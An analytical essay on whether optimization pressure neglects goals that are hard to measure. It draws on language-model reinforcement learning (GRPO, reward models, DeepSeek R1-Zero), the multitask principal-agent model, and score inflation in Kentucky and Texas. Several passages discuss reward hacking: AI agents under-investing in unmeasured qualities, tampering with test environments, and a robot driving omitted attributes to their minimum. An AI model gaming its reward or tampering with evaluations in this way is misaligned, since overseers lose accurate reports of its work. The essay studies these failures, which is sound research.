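# Does optimization pressure move toward the objectives that are easiest to measure?

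## The question, and what counts as neglect

Optimization pressure is a repeated push toward a higher score. A school is under this pressure when its funding depends on test results. A language model is under it during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The people who apply the pressure usually want several things and can seldom measure all of them equally well.

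Suppose a company trains a model to help students with mathematics, and wants correct answers and explanations that a student can follow. A short program can check each final answer against an answer key and will hardly ever be wrong. There is no answer key for clear writing, so the company hires people to rate the explanations, or trains a second model to imitate their ratings. Correctness and clarity both count toward each answer's *reward*, the number that training is designed to increase. Some weeks later, the model gets far more problems right. The question is whether its explanations have become clearer, stayed the same or got worse.

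Many people expect the writing to suffer because effort shifts toward whatever a machine can check. Economists formalize this idea in the multitask model, in which a worker divides effort among tasks that an employer measures unequally well. The expectation may be right, but it is easy to believe on thin evidence, because "suffers" can mean several different things and the goal a machine can check usually differs from the other goals in other ways too.

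### Goals that a program can score, and goals that need a judge

A *checkable objective* is a goal that a mechanical test can score, such as giving a correct answer, staying within a length limit, or passing a unit test (a small program that runs a piece of code and compares the result with the expected one). In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on training small models, Verma (2026) separates checkable objectives from others by what scores them, which is a learned judge in preference tuning and a program in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

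A *judged objective* has no mechanical test, so a person or a model scores it, usually with some error. The standard scorer is a *reward model*. Developers ask people to rank several answers to the same prompt, then train the reward model to predict those rankings. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), describes this procedure. Other developers use a language model as the judge. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a judge calibrated on a few human ratings, for domains with no objective measure of correctness.

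The line between the categories is less clear than their names suggest. In the "semi-verifiable" rewards of *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on each item of a rubric, and a formula adds up the weighted verdicts, scaled so that a perfect answer earns 1. The goal counts as judged because each verdict is an opinion, even though the arithmetic is mechanical.

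An *unscored objective* is a goal that people care about but that earns no reward, such as history in a school that the state rates only on reading and mathematics. Most of the disputed goals in AI training, such as helpfulness or writing quality, are judged instead, so they do influence the model, but through noisy judgments. Evidence about untested school subjects therefore applies less strongly to judged AI goals.

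Developers can also move a quality from one category to another by changing the reward. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its model R1-Zero using only rule-based rewards for correct answers and correct format. According to Wang and colleagues, its researchers left out reward models because they feared R1-Zero would learn to exploit the reward models' errors. No reward covered readability, and R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed languages. For the successor, R1, DeepSeek added a rule-based reward for keeping to one language, which made part of readability checkable. In the last stage of training, it also added a preference model's scores for helpfulness and safety.

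Whether R1-Zero is the clear case of neglect it appears to be depends on what its hard-to-read explanations are compared with. R1-Zero started from a base model with no instruction training, and that model's explanations may have been no easier to read.

### Lag, crowding out and decline

"Neglect" commonly refers to any of three findings. *Relative lag* means the less measurable goal improves, but more slowly than the measured one. *Crowding out* means the less measurable goal ends lower than it would have without pressure on the measured one. *Absolute decline* means the less measurable goal ends lower than it began.

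Suppose the mathematics tutor scores 50 out of 100 for correctness and 60 for clarity before training, and 80 and 65 after training on both rewards. Correctness has gained 30 points and clarity 5, so there is relative lag. Clarity has still risen, so there is no absolute decline. We can't tell from these four scores whether there is crowding out, because that depends on how clarity would have changed without training on the measured goal, correctness. To find out, the company would have to train a second copy of the original model on clarity alone.

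| Clarity after training on clarity alone | Clarity after training on both | Effect of the correctness reward on clarity |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 65 | None: relative lag without crowding out |
| 75 | 65 | Crowding out of 10 points |
| 61 | 65 | Spillover of 4 points |

*Spillover*, in the last row, means that pressure on one goal also improves another that is not rewarded. This happens in practice. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), researchers applied reinforcement learning to a model using only questions related to GSM8K and MATH, two English-language sets of mathematics problems. GSM8K scores rose from 82.9% to 88.2%. Scores on MGSM-zh, a Chinese set that the training did not cover, rose from 73.2% to 79.6%, a slightly larger gain. But school mathematics in another language is closer to the trained task than clear prose is.

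An absolute decline also needs a counterfactual before we can attribute it to the measured goal. Suppose clarity fell from 60 to 55. If training on clarity alone also ended at 55, perhaps because the judge was poor, then the correctness reward did not cause the fall.

The answer can depend on how much training the counterfactual run gets. Suppose the company trained on 1,000 mathematics prompts and 1,000 writing prompts. A comparison run on the same 1,000 writing prompts shows whether the mathematics interfered with the writing. A run on 2,000 writing prompts also counts the writing practice that mathematics displaced. In a school timetable, displaced practice accounts for most of the effect, since an extra hour of arithmetic takes an hour from something else.

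*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) makes this kind of comparison by training language models on checkable prompts such as mathematics, on open-ended chat prompts, and on a mixture of the two. When one reward model scored the whole mixture, joint training kept the gains in mathematics and recovered most of the open-ended quality that chat training alone had produced. The remaining shortfall counts as crowding out under the strict definition, even though the model's open-ended answers had improved. Chat training alone also raised scores in the checkable domains, a spillover from open-ended training that the usual worry leaves out.

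Relative lag also has a weakness, because the two gains are rarely measured in the same unit. Thirty points of accuracy and five points on a rating scale are hard to compare, and if clarity started at 60 and the raters never give more than 70, it could have gained only ten points. A reward near its maximum is in *saturation*, which means that no training could improve it much, so a lag caused by saturation is not a sign of neglect.

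### Two laws about indicators

People often cite two older maxims in place of an answer to the question. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, the social psychologist Donald Campbell (1976) stated what is now called Campbell's law: the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. In one of his examples, a teaching experiment in Texarkana, contractors stood to earn money for each pupil's gain on an achievement test, and they taught the pupils the answers to items on the final test.

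Campbell wrote of "laws" in the plural, and the two effects he described can occur separately. Corruption of the indicator produces *score inflation*, in which a score rises more than what it is meant to measure. Researchers look for it with an *audit measure*, a second, unrewarded measure of the same goal that shows whether gains on the first are real. Distortion of the process includes *curriculum narrowing*, a shift of teaching time or content toward what the test covers.

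Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In *Whither Now?*, the economist Charles Goodhart (1997) states that whenever a government relies on an observed statistical regularity for control, "that regularity will collapse", and says the law began as a joking footnote for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. The footnote was based on what happened in the early 1970s, when economists' equations for the demand for money became unreliable in most developed countries. The equation that broke down worst was almost always the one for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. In Britain, the equation for broad money failed while the one for narrow money held.

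Goodhart's law is about the relationship between a measure and what it tracks, so it doesn't cover goals that have no measure. If a tutoring model gets better at mathematics while its prose stays the same, its correctness score still tracks its mathematical ability, and Goodhart's law doesn't apply. The second half of Campbell's law comes closer, but it doesn't explain how effort would move from one goal to another. For a language model, that mechanism is simple enough to write down.

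### How training turns scores into changes in a model

Reinforcement learning of a language model repeats four steps, roughly as described in the primer *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026).

1. Sample. The model writes several answers to the same prompt. It picks each word partly at random, so the answers differ.
2. Score. A program, a reward model or both give each answer a reward.
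3. Compute advantages. The *advantage* of an answer is how much better it scored than the other answers to that prompt. It sets the size and direction of the update.
4. Update. The training software changes the model's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

*Group Relative Policy Optimization*, or GRPO, is a common algorithm for this, and *DeepSeekMath* introduced it. Older methods trained a separate model to estimate how good an average answer would be. GRPO takes the average of the group instead:

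advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four answers to one problem score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The group mean is 0.5, and every score lies 0.5 away from it. The population standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared gaps by the number of answers, is √(4 × 0.25 / 4) = 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The sample standard deviation, which divides by one fewer, is about 0.58, so the advantages shrink to about ±0.87. *DeepSeekMath* does not specify which it uses; Wang and colleagues write the formula with the population version. The choice rescales all the advantages in the group by the same factor and never changes their signs.

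In this basic version, every word of an answer receives the same advantage. If only correctness is rewarded, a muddled sentence in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the decisive step. These effects roughly cancel over many groups if muddle is unrelated to correctness. But if muddled solutions are correct more often, for example because they are longer and contain more checking, muddle will increase along with correctness. An unscored quality such as clarity can therefore get worse because it is negatively correlated with the reward, even if no effort is diverted from it.

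If all four answers score 1, each reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, but *OR Else* (2026) includes a small constant in the denominator of its version of the formula, which prevents division by zero. All four advantages are therefore zero, and the rewards produce no update. *DeepSeekMath* adds a separate penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which can still change the parameters a little. Four scores of 0 have the same effect, so the model learns nothing from a reward it always earns or never earns.

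### Measurability, ease and weight

People who say that training favours "what is measurable" often have in mind three properties of a goal that need to be separated. A goal is easy to measure if its score reliably reflects whether the model attained it. It is easy to improve if training can quickly raise its score from where the model starts. It carries a large weight if its score counts for a lot in the update.

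An objective that can be measured perfectly can still be nearly impossible to improve. Clay and colleagues trained models to produce one exact film quotation, with a reward of 1 if the text contained it and 0 otherwise, apart from a penalty for length. Qwen2-7B, which produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time at first, learned the task after some 40 steps without progress. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it, because it almost never earned a reward to learn from. They also found that partial credit for near misses can teach a model behaviour that it hardly ever showed before. How easy an objective is to improve therefore depends on the model's starting point and on how finely the reward grades its attempts, both of which are independent of whether a machine does the grading.

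When two goals are equally easy to check, optimization can still favor the one that is easier to achieve. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compared ways of rewarding a small model that answers questions by searching. One run gave credit only for answers that exactly matched the reference. Another gave partial credit for overlapping words. A third added a minimum reward of 0.1 for any answer in the proper format, even a wrong one. The third run reached the highest reward, 0.358, compared with 0.314 for partial credit alone and 0.216 for exact matches only. Its best rate of exact matches during training was the lowest, at 20.5% compared with 21.9% and 21.6%. These differences in exact matches come from one random seed and are too small to show that the format reward did harm. Still, the reward rose with no gain in correct answers, and measurability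 can't explain that because a program scored everything.

Weight is the hardest of these properties to pin down, because the weight a developer writes down differs from the weight that takes effect. Nathan Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on questions that the model gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong. With the population standard deviation and the 64 answers per question used in *DeepSeekMath*, the division doubles every gap from the mean if half the answers are correct and multiplies it by about eight if only one is. Nobody chose that emphasis, and according to Wang and colleagues, the developers of OLMo 3, an open language model, dropped the division for this reason. With several rewards, the order of adding and normalizing also matters, which is discussed with the experiments on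 two checkable rewards.

In the tutoring example, correctness may well have all of these advantages over clarity. A program checks it, the model starts with plenty of room to improve, and the company, trusting the score, gives it most of the weight. If clarity then lags, we can't tell why from the lag alone, and each cause has a different remedy. If the problem was measurement, a better judge helps. If it was ease of improvement, a harder or more finely graded reward helps. If it was weight, the company can change a number in a configuration file. So in each case, in schools and workplaces as much as in AI training, the question is which of the three caused the lag.

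## What economic theory predicts when only some work can be measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) introduced the multitask model with a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to give up creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills on the test. In the model, either side can be right, depending on how doing more of one kind of teaching changes how much effort the other takes.

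### How pay divides a teacher's effort

Take a teacher who puts effort t₁ into basic skills and t₂ into creative thinking. The school can't see effort. It sees a test score, equal to t₁ plus a random error with variance σ₁², and perhaps some measure of creative thinking, equal to t₂ plus an error with variance σ₂². It pays a salary plus α₁ for each point on the test and α₂ for each point on the other measure. Effort costs the teacher C(t₁, t₂), expressed in money, and r stands for how strongly the teacher dislikes an uncertain income. If the two errors are independent, the contract is worth as much to the teacher as a certain income of

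salary + α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ − C(t₁, t₂) − ½r(α₁²σ₁² + α₂²σ₂²)

The last term is the price of bearing risk. It depends on the pay rates but not on effort, so it drops out when the teacher decides how hard to work. The first-order conditions are

α₁ = C₁ and α₂ = C₂

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of a little more effort on basic skills and on creative thinking. The teacher adds effort to each activity until the next unit costs as much as it pays. Noise appears in neither condition. At the same pay rates, a teacher whose students sit an unreliable test chooses the same efforts as one whose students sit a perfect test.

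If nobody can measure creative thinking, the teacher's pay can't depend on it (α₂ = 0), so the teacher works on it only until more effort would become unpleasant (C₂ = 0). The teacher usually still puts in some effort, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a limit and need incentives only beyond it.

### Substitutes and complements

The two activities affect each other through the cross term C₁₂, which is the change in the marginal cost of creative thinking when the teacher does more on basic skills. If it is positive, the activities are *substitutes*: an hour of drilling leaves the teacher more tired and makes an hour of open discussion harder. If it is negative, they are *complements*: preparing a good lesson on fractions also makes the discussion easier to run. Differentiating the first-order conditions with α₂ = 0 gives the response of creative thinking to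 test-based pay:

change in t₂ per unit of α₁ = −C₁₂ / (C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²)

The denominator is positive for any strictly convex cost function, so the sign depends only on the cross term.

A simple cost function makes the sizes concrete:

C = ½(t₁ − 1)² + ½(t₂ − 1)² + c·t₁t₂

Here the cross term is the constant c. With pay only for basic skills, the conditions are t₁ − 1 + c·t₂ = α₁ and t₂ − 1 + c·t₁ = 0. Their solution is t₁ = (1 + α₁ − c)/(1 − c²) and t₂ = (1 − c − cα₁)/(1 − c²).

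| Cross term c | Efforts (t₁, t₂) at α₁ = 0 | Efforts (t₁, t₂) at α₁ = 0.5 | Change in creative thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (substitutes) | (0.67, 0.67) | (1.33, 0.33) | −0.33: crowding out |
| 0 (independent) | (1.00, 1.00) | (1.50, 1.00) | None |
| −0.25 (complements) | (1.33, 1.33) | (1.87, 1.47) | +0.13: spillover |

In all three rows, the test measures basic skills and nothing measures creative thinking. Yet the same bonus halves the effort on creative thinking in the top row and raises it in the bottom row. Even when the two tasks are substitutes, the teacher's total effort rises from 1.33 to 1.67 units, so only half of the added effort on basic skills comes from creative thinking.

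The link has to come from the teacher's costs. Creative thinking may be worth more to the school when students also know their basic skills, but that benefit to the school gives the teacher no reason to teach both.

### What noise does to the employer's choice

A school that understands all this chooses α₁ with both activities in mind. Let B₁ and B₂ be the value to the school of a little more effort on basic skills and on creative thinking. When nobody can measure creative thinking, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the best pay rate on the test is

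α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

The formula follows from the teacher's conditions. Each extra unit of effort on basic skills changes effort on creative thinking by −C₁₂/C₂₂, so the numerator is the value of that unit, including the effect of the change in creative thinking. The denominator lowers the pay rate to allow for risk, and noise in the test appears only there.

Suppose a unit of either kind of effort is worth 1 to the school. If the two are substitutes with c = 0.5 and the test is perfect, the best bonus rate is 0.5, the rate used in the table. The value of the teaching minus the teacher's cost is 1.00 with no bonus, 1.17 at a rate of 0.5, and 1.00 again at a rate of 1, where effort on creative thinking falls to zero. The best available bonus can therefore crowd out some effort on creative thinking. A rate of 1 pays the teacher the full value of basic skills,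 which would be right if they were the teacher's only duty, but here it gains the school nothing over a fixed salary.

Noise in the measure of creative thinking also lowers the best pay rate for basic skills, even though the basic skills test is perfect. In the same example, the school would pay 1 for each activity if it could measure both perfectly. If rσ₂², the risk aversion multiplied by the noise in the measure of creative thinking, rises to 1, the best rates fall to 0.75 for basic skills and 0.5 for creative thinking. With no usable measure of creative thinking, they fall to 0.5 and 0. Effort on basic skills is 1.33 in all three cases, while effort on creative thinking falls from 1.33 to 0.83 and then to 0.33.

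The activity that is harder to measure therefore loses effort because the employer gives it less weight, in the sense used in the previous section. If the employer ignored the noise and kept both pay rates at 1, effort would not shift, but the employer would have to pay the teacher more for bearing the risk.

### Weak incentives and separate jobs

Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to argue for weak incentives, and in the extreme case for none. In their example, a homeowner wants a contractor to finish on time, which is easy to check, and to be courteous and careful about detail, which is not. Suppose how hard the job is for the contractor depends only on the total attention it takes, not on how that attention is divided. Then with any bonus for finishing on time, the contractor will give all their attention to timeliness and none to detail. If a careless job is worth nothing to the homeowner,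 the best bonus is zero, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk. Under a fixed price, the contractor will still give the job a comfortable amount of attention and, being indifferent about how to divide it, will follow the homeowner's wishes.

The other remedy is to divide the tasks between workers. In a version of the model with two identical workers, the employer does best by giving one the tasks that are easiest to monitor, with strong incentives, and the other the tasks that are hardest to monitor, with weak incentives. The worker with strong incentives then has no harder-to-monitor tasks to neglect. More generally, Holmstrom (2018) says in slides for a Nobel lecture that an employer can encourage a task either by paying more for it or by paying less for the tasks that compete with it.

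Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that an employer can't give the speed of a piece of work to one person and its quality to another. They also note that their results on fixed wages and separate jobs rely on the version of the model in which cost depends only on total attention, which excludes complements. Treating crowding out as the theory's general prediction means accepting that assumption. The randomized trials of performance pay, discussed later, test which case holds in practice.

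### Carrying the model over to AI

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) was an early application of this reasoning to reward design. Developers of a self-driving car can easily reward it for arriving quickly, but would struggle to reward the small accommodations to other drivers that keep traffic moving. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a weaker reward for speed may work better in this case, and that developers should sometimes not reward an easily measured outcome at all.

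Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, make a much stronger claim: any AI agent that training has optimized will put too little effort into the qualities its evaluators don't cover. They assume that

- the quality of an answer has several dimensions;
- the evaluation covers only some of them;
- the agent responds to the evaluation;
- the agent divides a fixed budget of resources among the dimensions.

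They also assume that each quality depends only on the effort put into it, with diminishing returns. Economists call this *separable* production.

The agent then behaves as if it maximized a weighted sum of the qualities. The effective weight of a covered quality is

λ × (weight in the reward) + (1 − λ) × (true value to the designer)

and the effective weight of an uncovered one is only (1 − λ) × (true value). The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the agent's behaviour that follows the evaluation instead of the designer's real aims. Proposition 1 states that every uncovered quality gets no more effort than the designer would choose, and strictly less if both amounts are above zero, and that the overall result is worse than it could have been. The *distortion index* of a quality is its effective weight divided by its true value. All uncovered qualities share the lowest value, 1 −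 λ.

Suppose the mathematics tutor from the previous section has one unit of effort to divide between correctness and clarity. Each quality is worth 1 and equals the square root of the effort put into it, and λ is 0.5. The best division is then in proportion to the squares of the effective weights. Before the developers add a reward, the weights are 0.5 and 0.5, so each quality gets half the effort, as the designer wants. A reward of weight 1 on correctness alone changes the effective weights to 1 and 0.5, so correctness gets 0.8 of the effort and clarity 0.2.

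A covered quality can get too much effort even when its index is below 1, contrary to what Wang and Huang state. If the reward on correctness has weight 0.8, its index is 0.9, but correctness gets 0.76 of the effort, well above the ideal half. Under their first-order conditions, the index should be compared with the value of an extra unit of budget to the agent divided by its value to the designer, a ratio of 0.73 here. The reward undervalues correctness but still draws too much effort to it because clarity has no reward.

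### How much follows from the budget

The fixed budget makes crowding out hard to avoid. Suppose instead that the agent can use as much effort as it likes, and each unit lowers its utility by about 0.35. It again starts with half a unit on each quality, but rewarding correctness now raises effort on correctness to 2 units and leaves effort on clarity unchanged. The designer would still prefer 2 units on clarity, so neglect in Wang and Huang's sense remains. It comes from the factor 1 − λ, which reflects the assumption that the agent only partly shares the designer's aims, and not from the reward for correctness.

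Separable production also matters, because without it a reward for one quality can improve another. Suppose the tutor's answers have three qualities, and only correctness is rewarded. Careful reasoning improves both correctness and coherence, while a friendly tone takes separate effort. All three qualities are worth 1, and λ and the budget are as before. Without the reward, 0.8 of the effort goes to reasoning and 0.2 to tone, which is also the designer's ideal. With the reward, the split is 0.9 and 0.1. Coherence rises from 0.89 to 0.95 although it is unrewarded, and tone falls from 0.45 to 0.32. Wang and Huang say that correlation between qualities weakens the distortion without eliminating it. That is true of the set of qualities as a whole, but coherence in this example ends above the designer's ideal.

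With a limited budget, some quality must get worse, and separability extends the loss to every quality the measure doesn't cover. Even the first result holds only if the agent already makes the best possible use of its budget, because only then does a gain in one quality require a loss in another. A model in the middle of training hasn't reached that point. Training improves how it uses the same computation, so two qualities can improve together as long as there is room for improvement.

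Wang and Huang's section on complementarity doesn't fill this gap, because it concerns two ways of improving alignment, not two tasks. They state that wider evaluation coverage and a lower λ are complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. But their inequality implies the reverse. In it, the harm from poor coverage grows with λ, so wider coverage is worth less when λ is low. This is also more plausible, because an agent with λ = 0 would pursue the designer's aims under any evaluation.

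The model also leaves out measurement error, a more serious omission for this question. A quality is either in the reward or outside it, so an unbiased but very noisy judge of clarity would count as full coverage. Proposition 1 is therefore a result about unscored objectives and has little bearing on judged ones. A reward model that outputs a single number can still respond to many qualities, and Wang and Huang's index depends on that response, even though they argue that such a model covers only one dimension.

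Nobody has yet shown that the index predicts what training does. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for examining reward models, turns it into a score of how well a set of tests covers each quality. The experiments examine two finished reward models but do not train a language model against either, so they can't show whether the poorly covered qualities would deteriorate. "Reward hacking" also covers more than misallocated effort. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation, separates under-investment in unmeasured qualities from exploits such as tampering with the test environment, and advises against combining them into one rate.

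### An earlier and starker result

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, had already proved a more extreme theorem. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. If the robot's optimization settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could score higher by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise an included one.

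Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), for a total of 16, and the objective covers only revenue and engagement. As the system optimizes, it could pass through (5, 5, 5, 5), where the total is 20, the highest possible. If no attribute can fall below zero, it ends at about (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), for a total of 14.1. Someone who saw only the rise from 16 to 20 would conclude that the objective was working well.

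Another theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, large enough changes in any direction must be impossible or bad, and at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall very far.

The result is this stark because of two assumptions. The robot gives no weight to anything outside its objective, which corresponds to λ = 1 in Wang and Huang's model. Every attribute also uses up some of the same limited resource, so at the limit any attribute competes with any other and complements can't arise. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if the robot must hold the unmentioned attributes fixed, and the objective matches the person's preferences over the mentioned ones, every gain in the objective is a real gain for the person. The penalty in *DeepSeekMath* for drifting from a reference model resembles a loose version of this restriction, although it limits changes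 in the model's output generally, including good ones.

### What replaces effort in a language model

Risk aversion and the cost of effort are parts of the economic model with no direct counterpart in training. A language model has no income to protect and does not find work tiring, although a developer can imitate a cost of effort by penalizing long answers. Economic papers on AI tend to assume that effort is limited or costly. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) gives an AI agent a fixed capacity to split between useful services and an unauthorized task, and *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) gives it a quadratic cost of effort. Either assumption can reasonably describe an agent's behaviour, but it also fixes details that affect whether rewarding one goal helps or harms an unrewarded one.

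Even without risk aversion, noise can change the training update itself, whereas in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model it changes only the employer's choice of weights. Suppose answers to writing prompts differ in true quality with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.73. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1 + 3) = 2. GRPO divides each score's difference from the group average by the standard deviation of the scores, so in a large group an answer one unit better than average gets an average advantage of 0.5, instead of the 1 it would get from a perfect judge. An accurate checker on mathematics prompts causes no such reduction, so noise can shift the balance toward the checkable goal without any decision by the developers.

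Training also has limits that can make goals compete. The supply of sampled answers is limited, which lets mathematics displace writing practice, and developers may limit how far one update can move the parameters. The second limit can crowd out a goal even when it doesn't conflict with the others. For each goal, the *gradient* is the direction in which a small change of parameters improves that goal fastest, and its length shows how fast. Suppose the gradient for correctness has length 3, the one for clarity has length 1, and they are at right angles, so that progress on one has no immediate effect on the other. An update that follows their sum has length √10, or about 3.16. If the developers shorten every update to length 1, clarity advances by only 0.32 per update, compared with 1 if they trained on clarity alone.

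Shared parameters come closest to the cross term. The same parameters produce the tutor's calculations and its prose, so an update for one changes the other. For a small step along the sum of the two gradients, with no limit on its length, the change in clarity is proportional to

(correctness gradient · clarity gradient) + (length of clarity gradient)²

The dot product corresponds to C₁₂ with the sign reversed, so a negative value means crowding out and a positive value means spillover. If both gradients have length 1 and their dot product is −0.5, clarity improves by 0.5, half of what it would gain alone. If the correctness gradient is three times as long but its direction is unchanged, the dot product is −1.5 and clarity gets worse by 0.5. With the same angle between the gradients, crowding out can therefore either slow clarity's improvement or make clarity worse, depending on the length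 of the correctness gradient.

In *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026) draw a similar parallel between linked costs and the limits of a model's abilities, such as a model that can't avoid inventing facts without getting worse at something else. There is a general reason to expect a person's tasks to compete, since a school day has a fixed length and people get tired, but no equally general reason to expect the dot product of two gradients to be negative. This product can differ between pairs of goals and change sign during training, so researchers have to measure the gradients, as they did in some of the experiments on several checkable tasks.

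## Kentucky and Texas: score gains that a second test did not confirm

The teacher in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model divides effort between basic skills and creative thinking. A teacher under pressure from a state test faces a similar choice within one subject, because the test covers only part of a year's mathematics or reading. Researchers check whether schools have favoured the tested part by comparing a state's gains on its own test, which carries rewards and penalties, with its gains on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that carries few. A much larger gain on the state test suggests score inflation.

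### Forty words from a vocabulary

In *Measuring Up*, the testing researcher Daniel Koretz (2008) explains score inflation with an imaginary magazine that wants to hire student interns with large vocabularies. The publisher can't ask about every word, so he gives the applicants a test of 40 words that some students know and others don't. This small sample is enough to rank them reasonably well. Koretz then imagines stopping every applicant on the way to the test and teaching them the 40 words. Nearly everyone gets a high score, whatever their vocabulary.

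Suppose one applicant already knew 24 of the 40 words. Without the lesson, the publisher would reasonably have estimated that this applicant knew about 60% of words of that difficulty. After the lesson, the applicant scores 40 out of 40 and the estimate rises to 100%, although the applicant has learned only 16 words. The test has no flaw, and the applicant does know the words on it.

The thousands of words left off the test are as easy to test as the 40 on it, but the lesson leaves them out because they don't count toward the score. Of the three properties separated earlier, only weight explains this omission, and measurability plays no part. The same is true of much of the mathematics that a state test doesn't cover.

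### Why NAEP can serve as an audit

A second test can help check a score gain if it samples the subject differently and nobody has prepared students for it. Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, give several reasons to use NAEP. A national panel agreed on its content, so the questions don't follow any one state's standards. Each student answers only some of the questions, so NAEP can cover more of a subject than one student could finish. Trained administrators run the sessions instead of classroom teachers. In the years the paper studied, NAEP produced no scores for individual students or schools, so teachers had little to gain by preparing a class for it.

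Students may not try hard on NAEP because it has no consequences for them. Klein and colleagues argue that this should lower scores by about the same amount each year, so it should have little effect on the change between years.

Researchers compare gains on different tests by dividing the change in the average score by the standard deviation of students' scores. For scale, small classes in a Tennessee study raised third-grade reading scores by about 0.25 standard deviations.

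### Kentucky

Kentucky's 1990 education reform introduced a test called the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System, or KIRIS. According to Education Week (1998), the test emphasized writing, hands-on tasks and open-ended questions. The state rewarded schools that improved. If a school's scores stayed level or fell, the state sent in an outside educator and put the entire staff on probation. Between 1993 and 1994, the average score across five subjects rose from 26.4 to 33.2 points in grade 4 and from 27.9 to 38.4 in grade 12, Education Week (1994) reported.

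Ronald Hambleton and colleagues reviewed KIRIS for the state in 1995 and found that fourth graders' reading scores had risen by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on KIRIS between 1992 and 1994 but had not risen on NAEP. In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998), Koretz and Sheila Barron examined whether Kentucky's gains reflected real learning. They found that KIRIS mathematics gains in grades 4 and 8 between 1992 and 1996 were roughly four times the NAEP gains.

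In a survey reported in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), Kentucky teachers attributed their schools' first score gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills. Their answer is more believable because they had good reason to say the opposite.

Scores on Kentucky's KIRIS test rose far faster than NAEP scores, even though much of what KIRIS rewarded, such as essays and open-ended answers, took judgment to score. This makes it harder to blame score inflation on mechanical scoring.

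Some of Kentucky's improvement was real. Education Week (1999) listed it among only five states with statistically significant gains in NAEP reading since 1992. But this finding depended on which students took NAEP. According to an analysis by Lauress Wise, the fourth-grade reading average rose from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998, while the share of students excluded, weighted to represent the state, rose from 3.9% to 8.9%. Leaving out more students with disabilities could raise the average without anyone reading better. Wise estimated how the excluded students would have done on NAEP from their results on KIRIS, the test whose gains NAEP was being used to check. Hoff (1999) reported in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* that Wise concluded the gain was as large as first announced.

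### Texas

The Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) consisted mainly of multiple-choice questions. Students had to pass it to graduate from high school, and the scores affected evaluations of teachers and principals, and in some cases their pay. Gains were so large that people called them the "Texas miracle".

Klein and colleagues compared fourth graders in 1994 with fourth graders in 1998. On NAEP reading, white students gained 0.13 standard deviations and students of colour 0.15, close to the national trend. On TAAS reading, the gains ranged from 0.31 to 0.49, depending on the group. In eighth-grade mathematics, the NAEP gains were only slightly above the national gains, while the TAAS gains were much larger.

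Fourth-grade mathematics was the exception. Texas students gained between 0.25 and 0.43 on NAEP from 1992 to 1996, well above the national gain. Even here, TAAS scores rose by much more, though over a different period, 1994 to 1998.

The two tests also showed different trends in the gap between white and black students. On NAEP, the fourth-grade reading gap was one standard deviation in 1998, slightly wider than in 1994. On TAAS, the gap had shrunk to about half that size. Klein and colleagues suspect that schools with many poor and minority students spent more time on TAAS preparation. Saturation is another possible cause. If the best students already had nearly perfect scores, other students' scores could catch up even if their skills did not. But saturation also holds down the average gain, so without it the TAAS gains would have been even larger.

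In a separate study, Klein and colleagues gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after TAAS. Schools that did well on one of these tests usually did well on the others, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88. But the correlation between TAAS mathematics and the outside mathematics test was 0.02 for school averages, compared with 0.46 for individual students' scores. This pattern would be expected if schools differ greatly in how much they prepare students for TAAS, because preparation affects a school's average more than it affects which students do best within the school. The 20 schools came from one part of the state and were not a representative sample, so Klein and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from them.

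### A district that changed its test

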